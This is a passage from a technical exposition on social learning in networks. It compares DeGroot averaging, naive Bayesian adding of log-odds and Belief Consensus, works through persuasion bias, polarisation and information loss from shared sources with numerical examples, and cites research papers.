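A Bayesian would also average in the first round. If the agents are estimating a number and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the correct weights are the precision weights from the previous section, with zero weight for anyone an agent doesn't hear. DeGroot agents go wrong in the second round, when they use the same weights again.

Take the three agents on the line, with estimates y₁, y₂ and y₃ that each have a variance of 1. After one round, agent 1 holds the average of y₁ and y₂, agent 3 holds the average of y₂ and y₃, and agent 2 holds the average of all three. Agent 2 now has the pooled estimate, with a variance of 0.333, and should ignore whatever it hears next. Agents 1 and 3 should simply adopt agent 2's estimate. Instead, all three average again. Agent 2's new estimate is

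(5y₁ + 8y₂ + 5y₃)/18

Agent 2's own signal has come back to it from both neighbors, which raises the signal's weight from 33% to 44%. The variance of its estimate has risen to 0.352, so agent 2 has become less accurate by listening. Agent 1 gains from the same round because it hears about y₃ for the first time, and its variance falls from 0.5 to 0.375. In the long run, every agent's variance is 17/49, or about 0.347.

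DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to account for repetition "persuasion bias". It is a form of correlation neglect, because agents treat a repeated signal as new evidence. An agent's influence therefore depends on how well connected it is as well as how accurate it is.

DeMarzo and colleagues also show that opinions on many separate issues end up along a single "left-right" spectrum. If the agents use the same weights for every issue, the matrix T is the same for each, so the same pattern of disagreement always fades most slowly. On the line, this pattern has agents 1 and 3 at opposite ends and agent 2 in the middle, and it halves each round. After enough rounds, any remaining disagreement on an issue will usually have this form.

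The bias does not distort the final consensus if the network is balanced. Brandts and colleagues explain that, with equally precise signals, the consensus equals the pooled estimate exactly when the weights each agent receives, including its own, add up to one. Four agents in a circle who listen to themselves and both neighbours meet this condition, so each has an influence weight of 1/4. The three-agent line does not meet it, because agent 2 receives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 4/3 and the others receive 5/6 each.

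In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019) note that agents can construct balanced weights themselves if all links run both ways. In one method, the two agents in each linked pair count how many agents each hears, including itself, and give each other a weight of one divided by the larger count. Each agent keeps the remaining weight for itself. On the line, agents 1 and 3 then give agent 2 a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and all three influence weights become 1/3.

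In a star, the same correction moves the consensus from a poor estimate to the best one, but it slows convergence. With 100 leaves, each leaf must keep 100/101 of the weight on its own opinion, so differences between leaves take about 70 rounds to halve, compared with one round under equal weights. Golub and Jackson find no general link between speed and wisdom. Consensus is immediate both when everyone listens only to one agent and when everyone weights everyone equally, but it is wise only in the second case. In the first, it is no better than that one agent's signal.

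### Three ways to pool probabilities

DeGroot averaging with balanced weights gives the best estimate of a number, but it does not give the pooled posterior when opinions are probabilities. Suppose two agents have an even prior and independent evidence, and each assigns H+ a probability of 0.8. There are three common ways to combine their reports.

Suppose two agents each assign a probability of 0.8. Arithmetic pooling averages the probabilities, as in DeGroot's rule, and gives 0.8. Geometric pooling averages the log-odds, which are ln 4 = 1.39 for both agents, and also gives 0.8. As before, averaging leaves the agents no more confident than either was alone. Bayesian addition sums the log-odds to get 2 ln 4 = 2.77, or odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

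| Reports | Arithmetic | Geometric | Bayesian addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

In the second row, the agent at 0.5 has no evidence. Bayesian addition leaves the other agent's 0.9 unchanged, but both averages lower it, as if having no evidence counted against H+. In the last row, one agent has evidence worth 4.60 in log-odds and the other two each have 1.39 in the opposite direction, and arithmetic pooling leads to a different choice from Bayesian addition. Geometric pooling always makes the same choice as Bayesian addition if the weights are equal and the prior is even, but with unequal influence weights the choices can differ. On the line with its original weights, averaging log-odds leads to a consensus of −0.13, which favours H−, as averaging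 probabilities also does.

Philosophers have studied the Bayesian method as a rule for responding to other people's opinions. Under this rule, two opinions can together justify more confidence than either agent had alone, which Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call "synergy" in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains the multiplicative rule, known as "upco", as a way to add another person's evidence to one's own without learning what that evidence is.

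The gap between averaging and Bayes is widest when the prior is far from even. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) gives the example of a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the newborns who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are independent given the trait. If a newborn tests positive on both, averaging gives 45%, which is lower than the 70% from test A alone, but the correct probability is 98.3%. The positive result on test B is evidence for the trait because 20%, though below one half, is twenty times the base rate. In log-odds, the prior is −4.60, test A adds 5.44 and test B adds 3.21, for a total of 4.06.

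Adding more agents does not correct the lack of confidence. Suppose each agent's signal is right 80% of the time, so the agent reports a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 for H+. If H+ is true, the average report in a large group approaches 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is consistent with Golub and Jackson's result, which requires opinions that equal the truth on average, because these reports average 0.68 when the truth is 1. A large group with evenly spread influence will almost always choose correctly, but its stated probability stays near 0.68, while the pooled posterior approaches certainty.

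Averaging can also prevent agents from learning anything useful from each other. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, each newcomer to a society receives a private signal, hears the opinion of one existing member, and averages the two probabilities. With the same 80% signals, every opinion lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging therefore moves a newcomer from 0.8 to no lower than 0.5, or from 0.2 to no higher than 0.5, so hearing another opinion never reverses the newcomer's choice. One member in five favours the wrong hypothesis, the same share as if members had never communicated.

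### When averaging is right

Averaging gives the right answer when the agents are repeating one piece of evidence, like the rumour in the first section. It also helps when two agents read the same report differently. Suppose the report is really worth 1.4 in log-odds, but one agent judges it to be worth 1.0 and the other 1.8. Averaging gives 1.4, while adding gives 2.8, which counts the evidence twice.

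In many cases, agents' evidence partly overlaps. Suppose two agents each hold odds of 4 to 1, based on a shared source and a private source that each contribute a factor of 2. The correct pooled odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. Averaging gives 0.8, which is too low, and adding the log-odds gives 0.94, which is too high. An agent that cannot tell how much its neighbours' evidence overlaps may reasonably prefer the average, which never gives more confidence than the most confident report.

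### The case for DeGroot's rule

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models like DeGroot's as "mechanistic" because the agents follow a fixed formula instead of trying to infer what others know. An agent needs only its neighbours' current opinions and a weight for each. Hare and colleagues point out that such rules require no knowledge of the network, of how the agents' beliefs depend on one another, or of past beliefs. A Bayesian on the same network would need all three to separate new evidence from old. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* calls perfect Bayesians "implausibly powerful" learners for similar reasons.

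DeGroot's rule also guarantees agreement under mild conditions, which is useful when a group must act together, such as a set of sensors that has to report one reading. Agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because the agents in a star network can agree on a poor estimate. But when influence is spread widely and the agents are estimating a number, Golub and Jackson show that the rule comes arbitrarily close to the truth as the group grows. For a question with two possible answers, the agents can average log-odds instead of probabilities. If they use balanced weights and know the group's size, they can multiply the average by that size to recover the pooled sum of log-odds.

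## Repeated exchange: adding log-odds against averaging them

DeGroot agents average what they hear in every round. A Bayesian who hears independent reports adds their log-odds instead, and an agent might keep adding each time its neighbours report again. Reina and colleagues compare these two rules in a group whose members each receive one signal and then exchange opinions and confidences in synchronised rounds. They call the adding rule Weighted Bayes Consensus. The averaging rule, Belief Consensus, comes from work on sensor networks.

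### Adding, derived from Bayes' rule

Each agent reports an opinion x, which is +1 for H+ or −1 for H−, and a confidence c. Their product, y = xc, is the agent's log-odds.

By the rule for weighting votes, neighbour j's report multiplies the odds of H+ by e^yⱼ. Agent i multiplies these factors for all its neighbours, and its own:

P(reports if H+) / P(reports if H−) = e^yᵢ × e^yⱼ × e^yₖ × …

Correlation neglect enters at this multiplication, which is valid only if the reports are independent given the state. They are independent in the first round, when each report rests on one private signal. From the second round on, they share evidence, and the agent multiplies anyway. With an even prior, taking logarithms gives

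yᵢ(t+1) = yᵢ(t) + the sum of yⱼ(t) over i's neighbours

For the whole group, this is y(t+1) = (I + A) y(t). The matrix A has a 1 wherever the row's agent sees the column's agent and a 0 elsewhere. The identity matrix I includes each agent's own log-odds in its sum.

### Belief Consensus

In Belief Consensus, an agent moves towards each neighbour by a fraction h of the difference between them:

yᵢ(t+1) = yᵢ(t) + h × the sum of (yⱼ(t) − yᵢ(t)) over i's neighbours

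If links run both ways, agent 2 loses whatever log-odds agent 1 gains from it in a round. The group's total log-odds therefore never change, so if the agents converge, they converge to the mean of their initial log-odds. In matrix form the rule is y(t+1) = F y(t), where F is doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and each row and column sums to one. On the three-agent line, h = 1/3 gives the balanced weights from the previous section, which engineers call Metropolis weights.

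Olfati-Saber, Franco and colleagues devised the method in *Belief Consensus and Distributed Hypothesis Testing in Sensor Networks* (2006) so that sensors could compute the product of all their beliefs by communicating only with their neighbours. It works on connected networks with loops, where a message can return to its sender. *Differentially Private Distributed Inference for Multicenter Clinical Studies* (2024) applies the idea to medical centres that want to compute their joint log-likelihood without exposing their data.

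### The line, round by round

The pooled posterior for the three agents on the line is 0.3, a probability of 0.57 for H+.

| Round | Adding: agents 1, 2, 3 | Averaging: agents 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, −1.5, 0.8 | 1.00, −1.50, 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.5, 0.3, −0.7 | 0.17, 0.10, 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.2, −0.9, −0.4 | 0.14, 0.10, 0.06 |
| 3 | −1.1, −1.5, −1.3 | 0.13, 0.10, 0.07 |
| 5 | −6.5, −9.3, −6.7 | 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 |
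| Limit | no limit | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |

When the agents add log-odds, agent 2 has exactly the pooled posterior after one round but no longer has it after the second. By then all three agents favour H−, and they continue to favour it in every later round. After five rounds, agent 2 puts the odds against H+ at about 11,000 to 1.

Averaging gives everyone the right choice after one round. But the average understates their confidence, so they have to multiply it by three to recover the total of 0.3. If they don't know the size of the group, they can find it by averaging a second number, which starts at 1 for one agent and 0 for the others. This average converges to one divided by the size of the group.

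The missing factor matters whenever the threshold isn't zero. The three lookouts from the earlier example should flee unless their summed log-odds fall below −3.0. If none of them sees a predator, the sum is −4.16, so they should stay. But the average is only −1.39, so they would wrongly flee if they compared it with −3.0 instead of −1.0, the threshold divided by three.

### Why adding favours the middle

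When agents add their neighbours' log-odds to their own, they copy signals along the links. After three rounds, agent 2 holds five copies of agent 1's signal, seven of its own and five of agent 3's, so its log-odds are 5 × 1.0 − 7 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.8 = −1.5. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan prove in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* that, in general, the number of copies of agent j's signal that agent i holds after t rounds is the number of t-step routes from j to i, where staying in place counts as a step. Agent i's belief is what Bayes' rule would give if every copy it holds were a separate observation.

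In the long run, the leading eigenvector of I + A determines how these copies are shared out. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix rescales without changing its shape. On the line there are three. The pattern (1, √2, 1) grows by a factor of 2.41 in every round. The pattern (1, 0, −1) keeps its size, which is why agents 1 and 3 stay exactly 0.2 apart forever. The pattern (1, −√2, 1) shrinks and flips its sign. Any set of starting opinions is a mixture of the three, and the growing one soon drowns out the others. Its share of the mixture has the same sign as

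1.0 − √2 × 1.5 + 0.8 = −0.32

so all three agents end up favouring H−. The pooled posterior weights the agents equally, whereas repeated adding gives agent 2 a weight of 1.41 relative to the others. With agents 1 and 3 at 1.0 and 0.8, the rule leads to the wrong choice whenever agent 2's log-odds lie between −1.8 and −1.27. Outside that range its choice is right, although its confidence is not.

On larger networks, the weights are the agents' eigenvector centralities. If links run both ways, an agent's centrality is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' centralities, so well-connected neighbours increase its weight. The centralities are all equal only on regular graphs, where every agent has the same number of neighbours. If agents 1 and 3 could also see each other, the network would be regular, and everyone would hold log-odds of 0.3 after one round, 0.9 after two, 2.7 after three and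 8.1 after four. They would make the right choice, but after four rounds they would assign it a probability of 0.9997 instead of 0.57.

On a regular graph, adding is the same as averaging without the division. On other graphs, the two can differ considerably in which agents they favour, and adding doesn't always perform worse. The table compares the influence weights that determine the final choice under repeated adding with those under DeGroot's rule when agents weight everyone they hear equally.

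| Agent | Adding | DeGroot, equal weights | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a line of three | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.333 |
| End of a line of ten | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Hub of a star with 100 leaves | 0.091 | 0.336 | 0.010 |

On a long line, adding log-odds underweights the ends much more than DeGroot's rule does. On a large star, adding is far better than DeGroot's rule, because the hub's influence weight under adding is 1/(1 + √n) for n leaves, which approaches zero as the star grows. Belief Consensus gives the ideal weights in all three cases.

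### Speed against accuracy

Reina and colleagues simulated both rules in groups of 50 agents, with 1,000 runs. They placed the agents at random in a square and linked any two closer than a set distance, which makes a random geometric graph. They chose this kind of network because it resembles groups whose members perceive only those nearby, and they report similar results on other kinds.

They drew each agent's accuracy from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and replaced any value below 0.5 with its mirror image, so 0.4 became 0.6. They varied the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.25. Increasing it makes the agents more varied but also raises their average accuracy, from about 54% to nearly 70%.

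At each level of variety, groups that added log-odds reached consensus sooner, but groups that averaged them were right more often. Both rules became more accurate as variety increased, which the researchers attribute to the higher average accuracy. They measured accuracy only in runs that ended in unanimous agreement.

The loss of accuracy fits the eigenvector result. When agents are scattered at random, some areas are denser than others, and the leading eigenvector tends to concentrate on the dense areas. A few dozen agents in one dense area can then determine the whole group's decision, even though agents elsewhere also have evidence.

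Reina and colleagues link the speed of adding to its instability, since the signs of the log-odds soon settle as the values grow. They suggest that averaging could borrow this advantage without the bias, by using

y(t+1) = (eI + F) y(t)

where e is a small positive number that the designer chooses. Each agent takes the usual average and then adds e times its own previous value. The leading eigenvector gives every agent the same weight, as in Belief Consensus, but the values now grow by a factor of 1 + e per round. The sign that finally dominates is therefore the sign of the true mean.

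The proposal removes the bias of adding, but it probably doesn't speed up the choice. Dividing every agent's log-odds by 1 + e doesn't change their signs, and the divided rule is ordinary averaging in which each agent gives more weight to its old opinion. On the line with e = 1, agent 2's log-odds go from −1.5 to −1.4, −1.2, −0.8, 0 and 1.6, so it takes five rounds to favour H+, compared with one under plain averaging. With e = 0.1, it takes two. Slower averaging helps only on networks where opinions would otherwise swing back and forth.

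Growth in the log-odds does change how soon an agent reaches a fixed level of confidence. An agent on the line that commits only when its log-odds reach 2 would never commit under Belief Consensus, but eventually would under the modified rule. However, the pooled evidence amounts to log-odds of only 0.3, so most of that confidence comes from repetition.

Adding seems to be fast for a simpler reason, which is that agents give each neighbour as much weight as themselves. Metropolis weights give neighbours less, so differences between leaves took about 70 rounds to halve on the star with 100 leaves. Under adding, the most persistent disagreement on the same star halves, relative to the common opinion, about every 3.5 rounds. On the three-agent line, where Metropolis weights reduce neighbours' influence only slightly, averaging is faster and more accurate.

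### Why an agent would keep adding

Reina and colleagues suggest that animals evolved to add cues before they lived in groups, because adding is a good way to combine independent cues such as sights, sounds and smells. Animals may later have used the same mechanism for social information, where the cues are no longer independent. This doesn't explain why they would keep adding if averaging works better. The researchers grant that the switch would be easy, since an individual benefits from belonging to a group that decides well. But they consider perfectly synchronised rounds very unrealistic for animals, and they expect adding to do much better when animals decide at different times.

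For people, *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) uses the psychological theory that one mental system is slow and deliberate and another is fast and automatic. People work out the correct Bayesian response the first time they hear their neighbours' opinions, then apply the same rule out of habit. If they report beliefs about a finite set of hypotheses, this rule is Weighted Bayes Consensus in another notation. Each agent multiplies its own beliefs by its neighbours' and rescales the result.

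Neither adding log-odds nor DeGroot's rule lets an agent become harder to persuade as it learns. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) calls DeGroot's rule "quasi-Bayesian" because a Bayesian would give new reports less and less weight over time.

### Certainty from limited evidence

Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that these agents generally become certain of one hypothesis, however weak their evidence. A hypothesis's score is the sum of the agents' log-likelihoods for it, weighted by the agents' centralities. The group's belief in the hypothesis with the highest score tends to one, unless several tie, in which case they share the probability equally.

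The outcome differs from the pooled posterior in two ways. Differences in centrality can put the wrong hypothesis first, and the group rejects the alternatives outright even if they are nearly as probable. If all agents have the same number of listeners and sources, they are equally central, which prevents the first error but not the second.

Rahimian and Jadbabaie's agents subtract each neighbour's prior before adding the log-odds, so a common prior counts exactly once, however many rounds pass. Reina and colleagues' rule adds the prior log-odds again in every round, which is harmless only when the prior log-odds are zero.

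Even if agents count the prior correctly, repeated exchange can make them count the same evidence so many times that it outweighs the prior. For example, 1% of newborns have the genetic trait, and a newborn who tests positive on test B has a 20% chance of having it. One doctor has seen a positive result, and a colleague has seen no test. After one exchange, both correctly say 20%. After two, they have counted the test twice and say 86%, and after three they say 99.97%.

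One remedy is to collect the reports before the discussion starts. Rahimian and Jadbabaie point out that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended gathering each person's judgement privately, and that combining those judgements by Bayes' rule would give the pooled posterior.

### Precision, position and silent neighbours

Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan study the same rule when the unknown can be any number. If signals are normally distributed, the consensus estimate weights each agent's signal by the agent's centrality times the signal's precision. An agent with half the centrality of another therefore needs a signal twice as precise to have the same influence. On the three-agent line, an end agent needs 1.41 times the precision of the middle agent to match its influence.

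In Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan's model, agents usually become certain of the value that best fits the weighted evidence, but this can fail when there are infinitely many possible values. They give an example where one value fits best but the agents' beliefs don't converge on it. Agents are guaranteed to become certain if their beliefs are continuous, the fit falls off far from the best value, and some other conditions hold.

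When few agents have any evidence, reporting confidence solves a problem with DeGroot averaging. In the line of ten where only the first two have signals, DeGroot agents amplify the second agent's signal. Naive Bayesian agents without evidence report a confidence of zero, so they pass signals on without adding an opinion of their own, and the second agent's signal gets about 1.9 times the weight of the first's. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan conclude that someone promoting a new technology can safely inform a tight cluster of well-connected people, as long as those people can convey how sure they are.

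### When naive Bayes turns into DeGroot

Agents who report only their best estimate of a number can end up following DeGroot's rule if they reuse their first Bayesian update rule in every later round. Rahimian and Jadbabaie show that this requires restrictive conditions, including a flat prior, which means that the agents have no initial opinion about the number.

Without a flat prior, the estimates can grow without limit. Suppose three agents all see one another, and their common prior for a quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each receives a signal of 1.0, also with a variance of 1. The prior and the signal have equal weight, so each agent first estimates 0.5. When the agents hear one another's estimates, each infers that the others also received signals of 1.0, and combines the three signals with one prior to get the pooled estimate of 0.75. In the next round, each infers that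 the others' estimates of 0.75 come from signals of 1.5, and moves to 1.125, which is higher than any signal they received. The estimates grow by half in every further round.

Even with a flat prior, a regular network doesn't guarantee that the consensus of estimates is optimal. Suppose four agents are in a circle and each sees both neighbours. Agent 1 has three observations and the others have one each. Everyone weights the estimates they hear by the number of observations behind them. Agent 3, opposite agent 1, should get a sixth of the influence because it has one of the six observations, but it gets only 3/28, or about 11%. If the agents exchange beliefs instead, they give every signal its proper relative weight, because each belief includes its own weight.

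### Polarisation between groups

DeGroot agents stop changing their opinions once they agree, but naive Bayesian agents keep updating because each treats the others' agreement as new evidence. Three naive Bayesian agents who all see one another and all hold log-odds of 1.0 will move to 3.0, then to 9.0. Levy and Razin (2018), in *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, study a rule that matches Bayesian updating whenever the agents' information is independent given the state. They find that under correlation neglect a society's consensus can shift over time and its beliefs can polarise, in contrast to results from DeGroot's rule.

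Adding log-odds can polarise a group. Suppose there are two trios, each with members who all see one another, and a single link joins one member of each trio. Everyone in the first trio starts with log-odds of 0.5, a probability of 0.62 for H+, and everyone in the second starts at −0.4, a probability of 0.40. The pooled posterior log-odds are again 0.3. After three rounds of adding, the first trio's log-odds lie between 9.6 and 11.6 and the second's between −4.8 and −8.2. Although the trios differed only mildly at first, their members are now all more than 99% sure of opposite answers. The link eventually leads all six to favour H+, but this takes eleven rounds. Under averaging, everyone's log-odds would stay between −0.4 and 0.5.

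In their survey *Echo Chambers and Their Effects on Economic and Political Outcomes*, Levy and Razin describe echo chambers as people first sorting themselves into like-minded groups and then failing to allow for how much of what they hear is repetition. They find the evidence for online echo chambers inconclusive, and cite a study in which people's online news sources were less segregated than their face-to-face contacts.

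The problem persists when agents act one after another. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017), each agent assumes that its predecessors relied only on private information. The agents' actions can again be calculated by counting paths through the network, and on almost all networks a few early agents can have enough influence to lead everyone after them to the wrong answer.

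## Known networks: weighting reports that share a source

Naive Bayesian agents make errors because they treat overlapping reports as independent. An agent that knows the network can identify and correct for the overlap, but this doesn't always recover the pooled posterior. Stolarczyk, Bhardwaj and colleagues study when it can be recovered in *Loss of information in feedforward social networks*.

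The agents are arranged in layers. Those in the first layer, the sources, each measure an unknown number with an independent, normally distributed error. Each source passes its estimate to some of the agents in the next layer, who combine what they hear and pass on the result. A final agent hears from everyone in the layer before it. Information never flows backward. Every agent knows the whole network and the precision of every source, and makes the best estimate it can, so any loss of information comes from the shape of the network.

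### Weights from the covariance matrix

Suppose an agent hears several estimates, each of them right on average. It lists their variances and covariances in a matrix R. The covariance of two reports measures how far their errors move together, and it is zero if the reports share no source. Among all weights that add up to one, the following give the combined estimate the smallest variance:

w = 1′R⁻¹ / (1′R⁻¹1)

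Here 1 is a column of ones, 1′ is the same list as a row, and R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. The variance of the combined estimate is 1/(1′R⁻¹1).

With these weights, every report has the same covariance with the combined estimate. If one report had a lower covariance than another, the agent could reduce the estimate's variance by moving some weight to it. A report that overlaps with many others has a high covariance with any average of them, so the agent has to reduce its weight until the covariances are equal.

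For two reports with variances a and b and covariance c, the first report's weight is (b − c)/(a + b − 2c). If c is zero, this is the precision weight. If the first report is only a noisy copy of the second, c equals b and the first report gets no weight. If c is greater than b, the first report's weight is negative.

Suppose every source has a variance of 1, and an agent hears three reports. Report A averages sources 1 and 2, report B averages sources 2 and 3, and report C averages sources 4 and 5. Each report has a variance of 1/2, so precision weighting would give each a third of the weight. But A and B share source 2, which gives them a covariance of 1/4, so the best weights are 2/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 3/7 for C. Together, A and B carry as much information as one and a third independent reports.

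### The smallest network that loses information

Without report C, the network has three sources, two intermediaries who share the middle source, and a final agent. A newcomer would be in the final agent's position if it met only agents 1 and 3 of the three-agent line after each had talked to agent 2.

The two reports are equally good, so the final agent gives each a weight of 1/2. Its estimate gives the three sources weights of (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The variance is 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 for the pooled estimate. The final estimate is only as precise as an average of 8/3, or about 2.67, independent measurements, even though it uses three.

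No other weights would produce the pooled estimate, which weights the three measurements equally. The middle source's measurement makes up half of each report, so its share always equals the other two shares combined. The final agent knows exactly how the reports overlap, but it can't remove the overlap without seeing the middle source's measurement.

With correlation neglect, the agent would still have given the two reports equal weights and reached the same estimate. But it would have believed that the estimate's variance was 1/4 instead of 3/8.

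The same loss occurs with log-odds. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, study agents who act in turn, receive normally distributed signals about a two-valued state, and reveal their exact beliefs. An agent that hears two neighbours who share an unseen source should multiply each neighbour's log-odds by 2/3 and add the results. This weight lies between the 1 used in adding and the 1/2 used in averaging. On the line, agents 1 and 3 report log-odds of −0.5 and −0.7 after one exchange. If their signals were normal and equally precise, the newcomer should move to −0.8, a probability of 0.31 for H+. The pooled posterior has log-odds of 0.3, which favours H+, so the newcomer makes the wrong choice even though it reasons correctly.

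### Giving a report negative weight

If the newcomer also hears agent 2's original report of −1.5, it can recover all the evidence. Agents 1 and 3 both included that report in their own, so the newcomer adds their log-odds and subtracts one copy of agent 2's: −0.5 − 0.7 + 1.5 = 0.3. The correct conclusion is therefore H+, even though all three reports favour H−.

Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, call this "anti-imitation". In their model, where agents act in turn and reveal their beliefs, it arises roughly when two agents observe a third but not each other, and a fourth observes all three. They prove that in any such group, the signals can lead some agent to a belief opposite to both its own signal and the beliefs of everyone it observes. On the line, agents 1 and 3 were only mildly against H+ after hearing agent 2, who was strongly against it,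 so the evidence agents 1 and 3 held themselves must have favoured H+.

Eyster and Rabin give a medical example in which doctors see what earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. If two drugs were equally popular last year, a rational doctor should think less of the one that was more popular two years ago, because more of its prescriptions last year were imitation. Eyster and Rabin doubt that real doctors reason this way, and suggest that failing to do so could help explain why doctors treated syphilis with mercury for about four centuries.

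### A test for loss

Suppose a third intermediary joins the lossy network and averages sources 1 and 3, so that each pair of sources has its own intermediary. Any two intermediaries still share a source, but each source now appears in two reports. When the final agent gives each of the three reports a weight of 1/3, each source therefore also gets a weight of 1/3, and the variance is 1/3.

Stolarczyk and colleagues derive a general test for networks with one layer of intermediaries. Each intermediary is assigned a number, which may be negative, and each source's total is the sum of the numbers of the intermediaries that hear it. The final agent can recover the pooled estimate if and only if some choice of numbers gives every source the same nonzero total. The test can also be stated using a matrix with a row for each intermediary and a column for each source, with a 1 where the intermediary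 hears the source and a 0 elsewhere. The final agent can recover the pooled estimate exactly when a row of ones is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows.

| Intermediaries hear sources | Numbers | Totals for sources 1, 2, 3 | Loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {2, 3} | a, b | a, a + b, b | Yes |
| {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | No |
| {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {2} | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | No |

In the first row, the totals are equal only if a and b are both zero. In the last row, the newcomer also hears agent 2, whose report has a weight of −1.

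The sources' precisions don't affect the result of the test. Multiplying an intermediary's report by its total precision gives the sum of its sources' measurements, each multiplied by its own precision. The pooled estimate is built from the same products, so the final agent only has to give each product the same total weight. With more layers, the test uses the actual weights, and the vector of source precisions must be a weighted sum of the rows of the product of all the weight matrices.

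### The W-shaped pattern

The lossy network looks like a W if the three sources are drawn above the two intermediaries. In general, a network contains a W if two agents in the same layer share a source and each also has a source that the other lacks, even if these sources are several layers upstream. Stolarczyk and colleagues prove that if every agent passes on its estimate, every network that loses information contains a W.

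To see why, suppose a network has no W. Then any two agents in a layer either have no sources in common, or one agent's sources include all of the other's. In the first case, their errors are independent and precision weights are optimal. In the second, the next agent can ignore the report based on fewer sources, because the other report already makes the best use of the same measurements. No information is lost in either case, so the final agent reaches the pooled estimate.

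A network can contain a W and still lose no information. The network with three intermediaries, for example, contains a W for every pair of intermediaries and loses none. Because a network without a W never loses information, the algebraic test is needed only for networks that contain one.

The proof assumes normally distributed measurements. In the 2017 version of the article, Stolarczyk and colleagues report preliminary work suggesting that networks whose sources make yes-or-no measurements also lose information only if they contain a W.

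### How much a shared source can cost

The worst case in the article has one hub and many other sources. Each intermediary averages the hub's measurement with that of one other source, which nobody else hears. The final agent weights all the reports equally, so the hub gets half the influence no matter how many intermediaries there are. With n intermediaries, the variance of the final agent's estimate is 1/4 + 1/(4n).

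| Intermediaries | Measurements made | Measurements the final estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.667 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.636 |
| 100 | 101 | 3.960 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 3.996 |

The final estimate is always less precise than four measurements combined. Stolarczyk and colleagues prove that no other network with one layer of intermediaries and the same numbers of agents gives a final estimate with larger variance. The proof requires at least four sources, at most one more source than intermediaries, and at least one listener for every source.

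The network also amplifies the hub's bias. Suppose each source's measurement is off by a constant amount that nobody downstream knows about. The final estimate is then off by the weighted sum of these amounts, with the same weights as the measurements. In the W, an error of 1 km at the middle source moves the final estimate by 0.5 km, compared with 0.33 km for the pooled estimate. With a hub and 100 other sources, an error of 1 km at the hub still moves the final estimate by 0.5 km, but moves the pooled estimate by only about 10 metres. If the biases are random and average zero, adding sources makes them cancel out in the final estimate, except for the hub's.

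In this network, an agent that treated the 100 reports as independent would arrive at the same estimate as one that accounted for their overlap, but it would be overconfident, believing the estimate's variance was 0.005 when it is really 0.25.

The loss can be much smaller if the intermediaries differ in quality. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, describe a reader who sees only many media outlets, each of which combines the same well-informed source with its own research. The source's error never averages out if all the outlets are equally precise, but a Bayesian reader can filter it out if there are two levels of precision.

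For example, suppose the source's measurement has a variance of 1. Half the outlets do research with a variance of 1, so they give the source half the weight. The other half do worse research, with a variance of 4, and give the source 80% of the weight. With many outlets, the first group's average is close to 0.5 × truth + 0.5 × source, and the second group's is close to 0.2 × truth + 0.8 × source. Taking 8/3 of the first average and subtracting 5/3 of the second cancels the source and leaves only the truth. The reader therefore benefits from half the outlets doing worse research. With 100 outlets, the best weights give the reader a variance of about 0.04, compared with 0.25 when every outlet does the better research.

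The algebraic test finds a loss in both cases but doesn't measure how large it is. The reader's large weights of opposite sign are also risky. If the better outlets share a small bias of their own, the reader multiplies it by 8/3.

### Random networks

Stolarczyk and colleagues also consider networks in which each intermediary hears each source with a fixed probability, independently of all other links. Such networks contain many Ws, but as the layers grow, the probability that no information is lost still tends to one if there are at least as many intermediaries as sources. If there are fewer, it tends to zero.

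With as many reports as sources, the final agent has as many equations as unknowns. János Komlós proved in 1968 that a large random matrix almost always has an inverse, so the final agent can solve the equations and recover every source's measurement. With fewer reports, it can't recover them all, and it can get the one combination it needs only by coincidence.

The result for enough intermediaries holds for any fixed probability of a link, but Stolarczyk and colleagues prove the result for too few only when that probability is 1/2. They conjecture that it also holds for other values. They simulated networks with link probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, using at least 10,000 random networks for each point on their plots. With 100 sources, the probability of no loss jumped almost directly from zero to one as the number of intermediaries passed 100. For networks with more layers, they conjecture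 that information survives if no layer is smaller than the one before it, and that some is lost if any intermediate layer is smaller than the first. Their simulations of four-layer networks support this.

### When every generation adds evidence

In these networks, only the first layer has evidence of its own. In Dasaratha and He's model, every agent receives a signal, and later generations also learn from earlier ones. They measure an agent's accuracy by the number of independent signals someone would need to be equally accurate.

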